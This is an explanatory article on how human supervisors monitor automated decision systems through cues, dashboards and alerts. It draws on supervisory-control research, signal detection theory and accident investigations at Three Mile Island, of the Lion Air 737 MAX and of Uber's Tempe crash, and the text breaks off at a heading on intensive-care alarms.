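# Supervising automated decisions through dashboards and alerts

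## What is a supervisor of an automated system able to see?

Computers now decide, or help to decide, who receives a social benefit, whom an employer invites to interview, which loans a bank grants and whether a brain scan shows a bleed. Organisations usually make a person, the supervisor, answerable for such a system. The supervisor has to notice when the system goes wrong and step in, mostly without seeing its internal workings. Instead, they infer the system's state from cues, such as a light, a daily total or a confidence score. An alert is a cue that interrupts the supervisor when a value crosses a threshold. Some organisations add a monitor, a second automated system that evaluates the first system's outputs and reports the result to the supervisor as another cue.

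### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT who did much to establish the term, chaired a US National Research Council workshop on it in 1983. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict definition, in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by sensing, acting and correcting without waiting for them. In a looser sense, the computer only condenses data into displays or turns a broad command into detailed actions. The two can look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts through the computer in both.

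The term comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed work and summarize the results for the manager. The summary is meant to leave out some detail. Because automated systems are complex and act partly on their own, Sheridan and Hennessy observe, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in them, and might not be able to take it all in even with full access. In their simplest example, an elevator operator directly sees a passenger approaching and presses a button to stop the doors from closing. Most supervisors cannot see the task directly and depend on what the computer reports.

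Sheridan and Hennessy describe the work as a cycle: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the experience so as to plan better. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds a step between monitoring and intervening, which is diagnosing the problem. The later steps depend on monitoring, since a supervisor cannot diagnose a fault without first noticing it. Monitoring involves judging both how well the system performs and how far to believe its reports on its own performance. The workshop's example of the second judgment is an operator wondering "Can I trust those warning indicators?" Operators act on what they believe about the system, whether or not the belief is correct, so someone who distrusts a sound system will spend the shift checking its low-level functions.

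### Approving each decision, or watching a stream of them

A public agency might use a system that decides 10,000 benefit claims a day. The agency could have an officer approve each proposed decision before it takes effect, or it could let the decisions take effect immediately and have the officer watch totals, trends and alerts. Both arrangements put a human in charge, but the officer sees quite different information in each.

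The approving officer sees one claim at a time, with its papers, and can compare the proposed decision with the evidence. No single file will show a pattern across claims, such as a refusal rate in one district that is twice the rate elsewhere. The officer who watches the stream of decisions might well notice that rate, but has no particular reason to open the file of a claimant whom the system has wrongly refused. A claim waits until the approving officer acts, whereas a decision in the stream stands unless the officer watching it intervenes.

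The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers oversight most consequential before an output takes effect, because a person can still prevent the harm. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also describes a mixed arrangement in which a welfare system decides the plain cases and an officer decides the unclear ones, such as a claim where income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. The officer has far less to read, but sees an unclear case only if the system flags it. The EDPS warns against relying on this, because a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over. Even if an officer signs every decision, the process amounts to an automated one when the officer accepts outputs mainly because the system produced them.

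### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervising an automated system is harder than it looks. It discusses process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate, rather than tasks chosen because people do them well. These are mostly checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

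Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people easily recall only what they recall often. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. Someone who has to take over in an emergency starts with almost none of that feel, and because something unusual has gone wrong, they need more skill than average.

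Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, going back to Mackworth's work around 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot for more than about half an hour keep up effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens. So an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be controlled, so Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

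An agency or plant installs a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check that those decisions are correct, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. No operator can follow the computer's rules in real time, so the operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to choose which ones to accept.

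*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies, and parts of it are specific to the industrial plants of its time. Benefit claims do not oscillate as a plant process can, and an officer who doubts a decision can often spend an hour on the file. The points about knowledge and practice seem to apply better to benefit claims. An officer who has not worked a difficult claim from start to finish for two years is in much the same position as an operator who only watches, and a disproportionate share of the claims that reach this officer will be difficult. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisited the argument through case studies from three domains that depend on complex technology, to identify where the ironies persist. Bainbridge's remedies were mostly about practice, either through some hands-on control in every shift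 or, failing that, on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the largest investment in training, because they rarely need anyone to intervene.

### Three conditions for monitoring

Bainbridge explains why people monitor badly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields drew up the framework after a seminar in 2025. It treats oversight as a loop in which the supervisor monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and it sets three preconditions for monitoring to work.

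The first is that the relevant cues are available, meaning that the supervisor can get them in time. Useful cues include a shift in the distribution of outputs, a broken domain rule, a valid confidence estimate, a discrepancy with an outside benchmark, or a sign that incoming cases differ from the training cases. A cue that arrives after a payment has gone out, or is scattered across three logs, is only nominally available.

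Second, the supervisor has to detect the cue. They may miss a figure that is on the screen all day because the interface is cluttered, the display changes too quickly, or they are tired or have never learned that the figure matters.

Third, the supervisor has to interpret what they have noticed by weighing several cues against each other and judging how likely and how serious a problem is. Prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of intervening affect this judgement. Gaube and colleagues suggest giving supervisors clear standards for what counts as problematic behaviour and feedback on how past cases turned out.

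Suppose the benefits agency's system starts to misread a new kind of payslip. If no display shows refusals by type of document, the cue is unavailable. If a display shows them on its fourth tab, the cue is available, but the officer may still miss it. An officer who does see refusals rising among people with the new payslip may attribute the rise to a batch of weak claims. The outcome is the same in all three cases, but the first requires better logging, the second a better screen, and the third better training.

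Gaube and colleagues add two preconditions for intervening once a supervisor has seen a problem. The supervisor must be able to act, and a workable action must exist in the situation. They build on the work of Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), who in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* require the supervisor to have causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

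The cues that matter depend on the supervisor's role. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Real-time oversight catches errors in single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight detects faults that emerge over many cases, as when a designer watches for drift in a model's behaviour and eventually retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order a retraining. The definition also places compliance oversight in real time, though the example seems much slower. In the agency, these supervisors could be an officer who handles flagged claims, an analyst who compares refusal rates month by month, and a lawyer who checks that the whole arrangement meets the agency's obligations. The analyst's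 charts would not help the officer much with an individual claim.

The framework sorts problems, and there is little evidence so far that organisations that satisfy it end up with fewer harmful decisions. Its designers tried it as a template in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, using it showed that two people shared the oversight duty in a way that risked each leaving it to the other.

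### Cues and the states they stand for

Even a supervisor who sees every cue and reads each one sensibly will sometimes be wrong, because the cues are fallible. The standard model of this is much older than AI. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it for visual perception from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, and others later extended it to judgment in general. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a person judging something they want to know but cannot observe, called the criterion, such as tomorrow's weather or whether a claim decision is wrong. The cues lie between the criterion and the person's judgment, like a lens through which the person looks.

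A cue's *ecological validity* is the strength of its relation to the criterion, and its *utilization* is the strength of its relation to the judgment, or how much weight the person gives it. The two can differ. An officer may rely heavily on a confidence score that has little to do with correctness and ignore a dull figure that has a lot to do with it. In the model, accuracy is the correlation between judgments and the criterion over many cases. In a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in their responses to inkblots. The median correlation with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47, which is clearly above 0 but far from 1.

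Cues are ambiguous because one effect can have several causes. Complaints to the agency may fall because the system makes fewer mistakes, because claimants have given up complaining, or because the online form has broken. Cues also overlap, so three reassuring figures from the same log may provide little more evidence than one. In addition, people often judge identical cues differently on different occasions. Brunswik granted that people judge imperfectly, but he put more of the blame on the "intrinsic undependability" of the relation between objects and cues in the world. If he is right, training can improve a supervisor's reading of a weak cue only up to a point, and further improvement requires a better cue.

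Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, apply the lens to AI systems. They distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a person perceives. In their account, how well the two match depends on whether the system provides relevant and available cues, and whether the person detects and uses them. Relevance is the useful addition, because a green light can be available, easy to see and correctly read as "the system reports no fault", yet have almost nothing to do with whether the decisions are right. They also point out that judgments spread. A certification body examines a system and issues a label, which becomes a cue for the buyer. The buyer's confidence then becomes a cue for the officer, who may never have seen any of the original evidence.

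### Hits, misses and false alarms

The supervisor or the monitor has to judge from uncertain evidence whether a decision is wrong. Signal detection theory describes yes-or-no judgments of this kind. The decision is either wrong or correct, and it is either flagged or not, so there are four possible outcomes. A *hit* is a wrong decision that is flagged, and a *miss* is a wrong decision that is not. A *false alarm* is a flag on a correct decision, and a *correct rejection* is a correct decision left alone. The hit rate, or sensitivity, is the share of wrong decisions that are flagged. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that are flagged.

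The theory distinguishes discriminability, which is how well the evidence separates the two states, from the criterion, which is how much evidence it takes before the answer is yes (Brunswik used "criterion" differently). Ordinary talk about accuracy combines the two. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains the difference with a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. Participant A recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. Participant B recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to know 50% of the new ones. The average of the shares of correct answers on old and new faces is 84% for A and 74% for B, so A seems to have the better memory.

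The comparison misleads. The theory assumes that each face produces a feeling of familiarity of varying strength, with old faces stronger on average and the two bell curves overlapping. It measures discriminability by the distance between the curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For A this gives 0.99 + 0.99, and for B 2.05 − 0, so both are about 2. Their memories are about equally good, but B says yes on weaker evidence. A test also has to include both states, because a participant who says yes to every face scores 100% on the old ones even with no memory of them, just as a monitor that flags every claim catches every error.

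Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same analysis for people who look for errors in the output of AI systems. (They call discriminability "sensitivity", a term that usually means the hit rate in medicine and engineering.) Two officers who are equally good at recognising bad decisions may report very different numbers of them, because one reports any doubt and the other reports only when sure. Better evidence or training can improve discriminability. Moving the threshold only trades missed errors for false alarms, or the reverse, and a threshold low enough to catch nearly every error may produce alerts that are mostly false. Langer and colleagues add that when the errors are unfair decisions, someone must first choose a standard of fairness to be able to distinguish hits from false alarms.

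Suppose the benefits agency's system decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 100 of them wrong, a base rate of 1%. A monitor checks every decision and flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. On the day, the officer sees only whether a claim is flagged. The officer finds out whether the decision was wrong later, if at all, through an appeal or an audit.

| | Monitor flags the decision | Monitor does not flag it | Total |
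|---|---|---|---|
| Decision is wrong | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Decision is right | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,900 |

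## What can a dashboard leave out?

On the day in the table, the monitor leaves 9,415 claims unflagged, and 10 of them are wrong. About 1 in 940 unflagged claims is therefore wrong, compared with 1 in 100 of all claims, so the officer has good reason to worry less about an unflagged claim. Suppose the monitor then loses its connection to the case files and flags nothing. All 10,000 claims go unflagged, and 100 of them are wrong. The absence of a flag now carries no information, but an officer who opens a single unflagged claim sees the same screen as when the monitor is working.

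Investigators of a nuclear accident, an air crash and a road death found that displays had left out information the people in charge needed, in a different way in each case. Averages leave out information in a fourth way, as simple arithmetic shows.

### A light that showed a command

The reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania heat water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure, and a relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators of the second reactor stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, the relief valve opened as it should, and the reactor shut down automatically. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped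 through it for more than two hours.

The control panel at Three Mile Island had a light for the relief valve. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, according to *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). The Commission also reports that the plant added the light after the valve stuck open a year before the accident.

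The crew had other evidence, and made sense of each piece in a way that fitted a closed valve.

| What the operators saw | How they understood it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The light showed the signal to close | The relief valve had closed | Left the backup valve behind it open |
| The water level in the pressurizer kept rising | The system had too much water | Cut the emergency water supply from about 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100 |
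| The drain pipe from the relief valve was hot | Heat remained from the valve's normal opening, and a valve had been leaking slightly anyway | Dismissed the reading |
| Water collected at the bottom of the reactor building | It came from an unknown source and might be radioactive | Stopped pumping it out of the building |
| The main coolant pumps shook violently | The shaking might damage the pumps or pipes | Shut down all four pumps |

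The rising water level misled the crew the most. It normally means that the system has plenty of water. But with the valve open, the pressure fell so low that the water in the reactor began to boil between five and six minutes into the accident. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. No instrument showed directly that the water was boiling, though someone could have worked it out from the pressure and temperature on the panel. The crew's training had also stressed the danger of filling the pressurizer completely, which makes the pressure hard to control.

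The hot pipe was better evidence of the valve's position than the light was. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and recorded temperatures reached 285°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, recalled a reading of about 230°F. He also remembered readings around 200°F on ordinary days because of the leak, so the crew had become used to a temperature that should have worried them.

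Shortly after 6 a.m., Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's supplier at the plant, asked on a conference call whether the backup valve was shut. The operators shut it at 6:22, which was 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. It is unclear whether Rogers's question prompted them. One operator gave two accounts, one that a supervisor from the next shift suggested it and the other that the crew could think of nothing else to try. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot reactor core was above the water.

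The light was only one cause of the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off within minutes. It concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the crew had left the emergency water running. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. There too the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water. But that reactor was running at only 9% power, the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed. A correct light would probably have shortened the accident at Three Mile Island considerably, but it would not have corrected the crew's understanding of the water level.

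### An alert that could not appear

Each Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft. If their readings differ by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds in flight, the message "AOA DISAGREE" should appear in front of both pilots. Boeing had installed this alert on every new aircraft of the previous 737 generation since 2006 and intended it to be standard on the MAX as well. However, the display software showed the alert only on aircraft with a separate, optional angle-of-attack indicator. Only about 20% of airlines had chosen the indicator, so the alert could not appear on the other airlines' aircraft.

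The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators, describes how Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. Boeing judged that the missing alert did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for a software update in the third quarter of 2020.

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX that had shown repeated faults. The replacement gave readings about 21 degrees higher than the right sensor, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. The difference was about twice the threshold for the alert that tells pilots the sensors disagree, but the alert worked only with an optional indicator that Lion Air had not chosen, so no message appeared.

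The false reading also went to MCAS, an automatic function that pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On the next flight it activated 12 times, and the crew took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, switching off the electric motor that moves the horizontal tail. They landed safely in Jakarta. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft and did not find the solution. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

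A pilot or mechanic who knew the alert from older 737s would have reason to read a blank space as a sign that the two sensors agreed. But the space would also be blank if the aircraft could not show the alert. KNKT found that the missing message made the failure harder for the pilots to diagnose, and harder for maintenance staff to diagnose and correct. The captain of the flight to Jakarta reported the disagreements in airspeed and altitude that the bad sensor caused, but could not report the alert because it had never appeared.

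Boeing held that the alert gave only supplementary information. The written procedure for the alert listed other errors pilots should expect but required no action, and after the crash Boeing again concluded in a safety review that the alert's absence was not a safety issue. This argument has some merit for the pilots on the last flight. They already had warnings about airspeed, altitude and control forces, and the control column had been shaking since take-off. KNKT found that the many alerts obscured the real problem. One more might have helped, or it might have added to the confusion. The argument is weaker for the mechanics in Jakarta. They had a night to work on the aircraft, and Boeing's maintenance guidance included a procedure for tracing the cause of this alert.

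The missing alert is one of the nine contributing factors that Molloy mentions, but KNKT did not conclude that a working alert would have saved the flight. FOX 13 Seattle's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that investigators said at a press conference that nine points combined to cause the crash. KNKT devotes much more of its analysis to the design of MCAS, which allowed a single faulty sensor to push the nose down repeatedly.

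### Uncertainty the operator could not see

Uber's self-driving division was testing a modified Volvo on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. The software did all the driving along a fixed route, while a human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

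Investigators used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how its software had classified the pedestrian. The following timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
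| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
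| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. As a woman walked steadily across the road, the software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it treated her as a new object with no history that was either standing still or moving with the traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

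Anyone who saw those labels changing would have concluded that the software could not identify what was ahead, but the operator had no way to see them. A tablet on the console displayed the route and the car's movement, and for the last 19 minutes it showed nothing that needed a response. Even when the software detected an emergency, it gave no alert during the one-second hold, in which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had introduced the hold because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

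The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the hidden uncertainty, as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to distraction by a personal cell phone. The operator had looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, looked down again six seconds before the impact, and looked back up only in the last second. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

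A better picture on the tablet would have made no difference that night because the operator was not looking at it, but a sound might have helped. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulation, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking alone would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements. These results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors, but they suggest that a useful warning was possible with the equipment of the time. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

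### An average that hides a group

A dashboard can hide a serious problem even when every sensor works and every alert is on. Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 benefit claims come with the new kind of payslip that the system misreads. Of the 100 wrong decisions, 50 are in this group and 50 are among the other 9,500.

| | Claims | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with the new payslip | 500 | 50 | 10% | 90% |
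| All other claims | 9,500 | 50 | 0.53% | 99.47% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 99% |

The dashboard shows 99% accuracy, which is correct. A claimant with the new payslip is nevertheless 19 times as likely to get a wrong decision as anyone else. The total conceals this because it weights each group's error rate by the group's share of the claims:

overall error rate = (0.05 × 10%) + (0.95 × 0.53%) = 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%

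Smaller groups can have even higher error rates without changing the overall rate. If the overall error rate is *e* and a group files a share *s* of the claims, the group's own error rate can be as high as *e*/*s*, up to a limit of 100%. With an overall error rate of 1%, a group that files 5% of the claims could have an error rate of 20%. The dashboard could still show 99% accuracy even if every decision for a group of 100 claimants were wrong.

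Watching the trend does not necessarily help. If errors in the payslip group rise from 50 to 70 while errors elsewhere fall from 50 to 30, the total stays at 100. The group's error rate is now 14%, but an officer who checks the trend line every morning will have seen no change.

The monitor's sensitivity is also an average. It catches 90 of the 100 wrong decisions, but these could be all 50 of the errors elsewhere and only 40 of the 50 in the payslip group. Its sensitivity would then be 100% for most people and 80% for the group that needs it most, and all 10 missed errors would affect people with the new payslip.

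All of this assumes that the agency knows which decisions were wrong. In practice it learns about many errors only when someone appeals, so the system looks more accurate than it is, especially for groups that are less likely to appeal. Suppose there are no audits, and 10 of the 50 wronged claimants in the payslip group appeal successfully, compared with 25 of the 50 elsewhere. The agency would then record an error rate of 2% for the payslip group instead of 10%, and an overall accuracy of 99.65%.

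### What it costs to show more

Three Mile Island needed an indicator driven by the valve's position, not by the command sent to it. The benefits agency has a similar choice. It can easily count the payment instructions it sends to the bank, but the officer wants to know how many payments reach claimants' accounts. Measuring the actual result usually requires another sensor or data feed, which can also fail and which gives the supervisor two readings to compare. Showing the readings only when they disagree takes less of the supervisor's attention, but it turns the display into an alert. The supervisor then needs to know that the alert is working before taking a blank display to mean that the readings agree.

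Extra instruments also help little if operators can't find them. At Three Mile Island, some of the relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel. Some members of the President's Commission favoured a complete modernisation of control rooms, but all agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage.

On the 737 MAX, the equivalent remedy would have been a notice that the disagreement alert was inactive. About four in five airlines would have had this notice on their aircraft permanently, and people soon stop noticing a message that never changes. The notice would probably work better as part of the checks before a flight or a shift, with a new message if the status changed later. Mechanics could have the same information in their own records, without taking up space in the cockpit.

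Status notices can also hide other signals. In the first minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed this, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew took eight minutes to discover the closed valves. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

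In Tempe, a tone could have sounded when the software repeatedly changed its classification of something near the road. By 2.7 seconds before the impact it had done so several times, so the operator would have had about two and a half seconds more than the actual alert gave. It is unclear how often such a tone would sound on an ordinary drive, for parked bicycles or windblown rubbish. A rule that requires more evidence produces fewer false alarms but leaves less time to act, and Uber's one-second hold was an extreme choice in that direction. Putting the labels on the tablet would draw the operator's eyes away from the road. Extra information is much less disruptive in an office, where a benefit claim can wait and an officer needs only a few seconds to read a note that the system interpreted the same payslip in three different ways.

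The agency already has most of the data it needs to break figures down by group, but the number of figures grows quickly. With 10 districts, 5 age bands and 4 types of document, the dashboard would have 200 groups, averaging 50 claims a day each. If every group had the same true error rate of 1%, about 18 of them would still show an error rate of 4% or more on any given day by chance. An officer who investigated each one would spend most of the week looking into random variation.

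The agency could add up the figures over a month, or highlight only the groups whose errors clearly exceed what chance would produce. The payslip group would be highlighted on the first day, with 50 errors instead of the roughly 5 expected at an error rate of 1%. But it would appear only if the agency recorded the type of payslip, and somebody would have to think of doing that before anything had gone wrong.

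## Why do supervisors stop responding to alerts, and what restores their response?

The benefits agency's monitor flags 585 claims a day, of which 90 were decided wrongly. An officer who opens the flagged claims will find nothing to correct in 11 out of every 13. The share of alerts that point to a real error, called the positive predictive value, is 90/585, or about 15%. It is this low because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. The monitor catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags only 5% of correct decisions, but that 5% amounts to 495 claims a day.

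### Why a better system makes its alerts less believable

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value (PPV) from the monitor's sensitivity *s*, its false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate of errors *b*:

PPV = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With *s* = 0.90, *f* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.01, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%.

Suppose the agency improves its system so much that it makes 10 errors a day instead of 100, and leaves the monitor unchanged.

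| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 495 | about 500 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 1.8% |
| Unflagged claims that are wrong | 1 in 940 | 1 in 9,500 |

The officers have almost as many alerts to read as before, but only about 1 in 57 now points to an actual error. An officer who reads 20 alerts a day used to find a real error on nearly every working day, but now finds none on about seven days in ten.

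The reason is easier to see in odds. In the original system, the odds that a decision is wrong are 1 to 99 before a flag. A flag multiplies those odds by *s*/*f*, which is 18, raising them to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. In the improved system the odds start at 1 to 999, and a flag raises them only to 18 to 999. To get back to 15%, the agency would also have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.5%, without losing any sensitivity.

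This assumes that the monitor catches the remaining errors as well as it caught the old ones. It may well do worse, because the agency probably fixed the obvious mistakes first, and those tend to be the easiest for a monitor to catch.

### Acting on an alert and relying on silence

The improvement makes a flag less informative and the absence of a flag more reassuring, so the officer should adjust two habits in opposite directions. The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer named these habits *compliance* and *reliance*. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert. In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are correct, so false alarms would reduce it. Reliance should depend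 only on how often the absence of an alert is correct, so misses would reduce it.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. When the gauge left its safe range, the student had to press a key. A quarter of the students had no help. The others had an aid that spoke a warning and was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of the 80 trials, and the students using them knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

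| Aid | Alerts that were real | Silent trials with no failure | Average response to a real alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 seconds |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid often missed failures still responded at once when it gave an alert, because its alerts were always correct. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond as those with the perfect aid. They were also slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people respond less, or later, to real ones. Here it mostly delayed responses. The students still responded to 93% of the real alerts, but apparently only after checking the gauge themselves.

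False alarms also damaged reliance, even though the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure and its users could have ignored the gauge until an alert came. Their joystick work suffered even before any alert. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and at most 131 in the other two groups, although the gap between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may reduce trust in the aid as a whole because they are obvious and annoying, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until later.

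Dixon and Wickens had seen hints of the same pattern in pilots who flew a simulated drone and watched its system gauges. In a follow-up, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues used eye tracking to compare a perfect aid with two that were 60% reliable (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

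Other laboratories have found that misses reduce compliance a little too, so the exact pattern is unsettled. The student groups were also small, and half of their trials contained a failure, far more than 1 claim in 100. Still, false alarms in these experiments slowed the response to real failures and disrupted the other work. This counts against the common practice of setting alarms to go off easily on the assumption that a miss can be a disaster while a false alarm takes only a moment's attention.

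### When does it make sense to ignore an alert?

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, varying the share that were genuine. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to that share, answering about half of the alarms when half were genuine. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none.

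Matching seems like a fair compromise, but it works badly when all alerts look alike. An officer team that opens 15% of the 585 flagged claims at random will open about 90 and find about 14 of the 90 errors. If checking a flagged claim is worth the effort, it is worth it for every such claim, and if it is not, the team should check none. The test is whether

PPV × harm prevented by catching an error > cost of one check

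If each check takes 10 minutes, the agency spends about 65 minutes for each error it finds at a positive predictive value of 15%, and more than nine hours at 1.8%. Nine hours may be reasonable for preventing a wrongful refusal that would leave a family without its home, but not for correcting an underpayment of a few pounds. An officer who skips alerts about small sums in the improved system may therefore be using the time well.

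Matching is easier to defend when the alerts differ. If the officer can see the reason for each flag and picks the 90 most suspicious claims, the team will find many more than 14 errors. People also have limited time, and answering every alert may mean neglecting something more important.

Even when it is sensible for an officer to ignore alerts, two problems remain. The officer spends the time on checking, while the claimant suffers most of the harm from a missed error, so the officer and the agency may disagree about which checks are worthwhile. Also, an officer who has stopped opening alerts will not find out that the alerts have improved. The agency could halve the false-alarm rate and see no change in behaviour unless it told the officers and gave them a reason to believe it.

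### Alarms in intensive care

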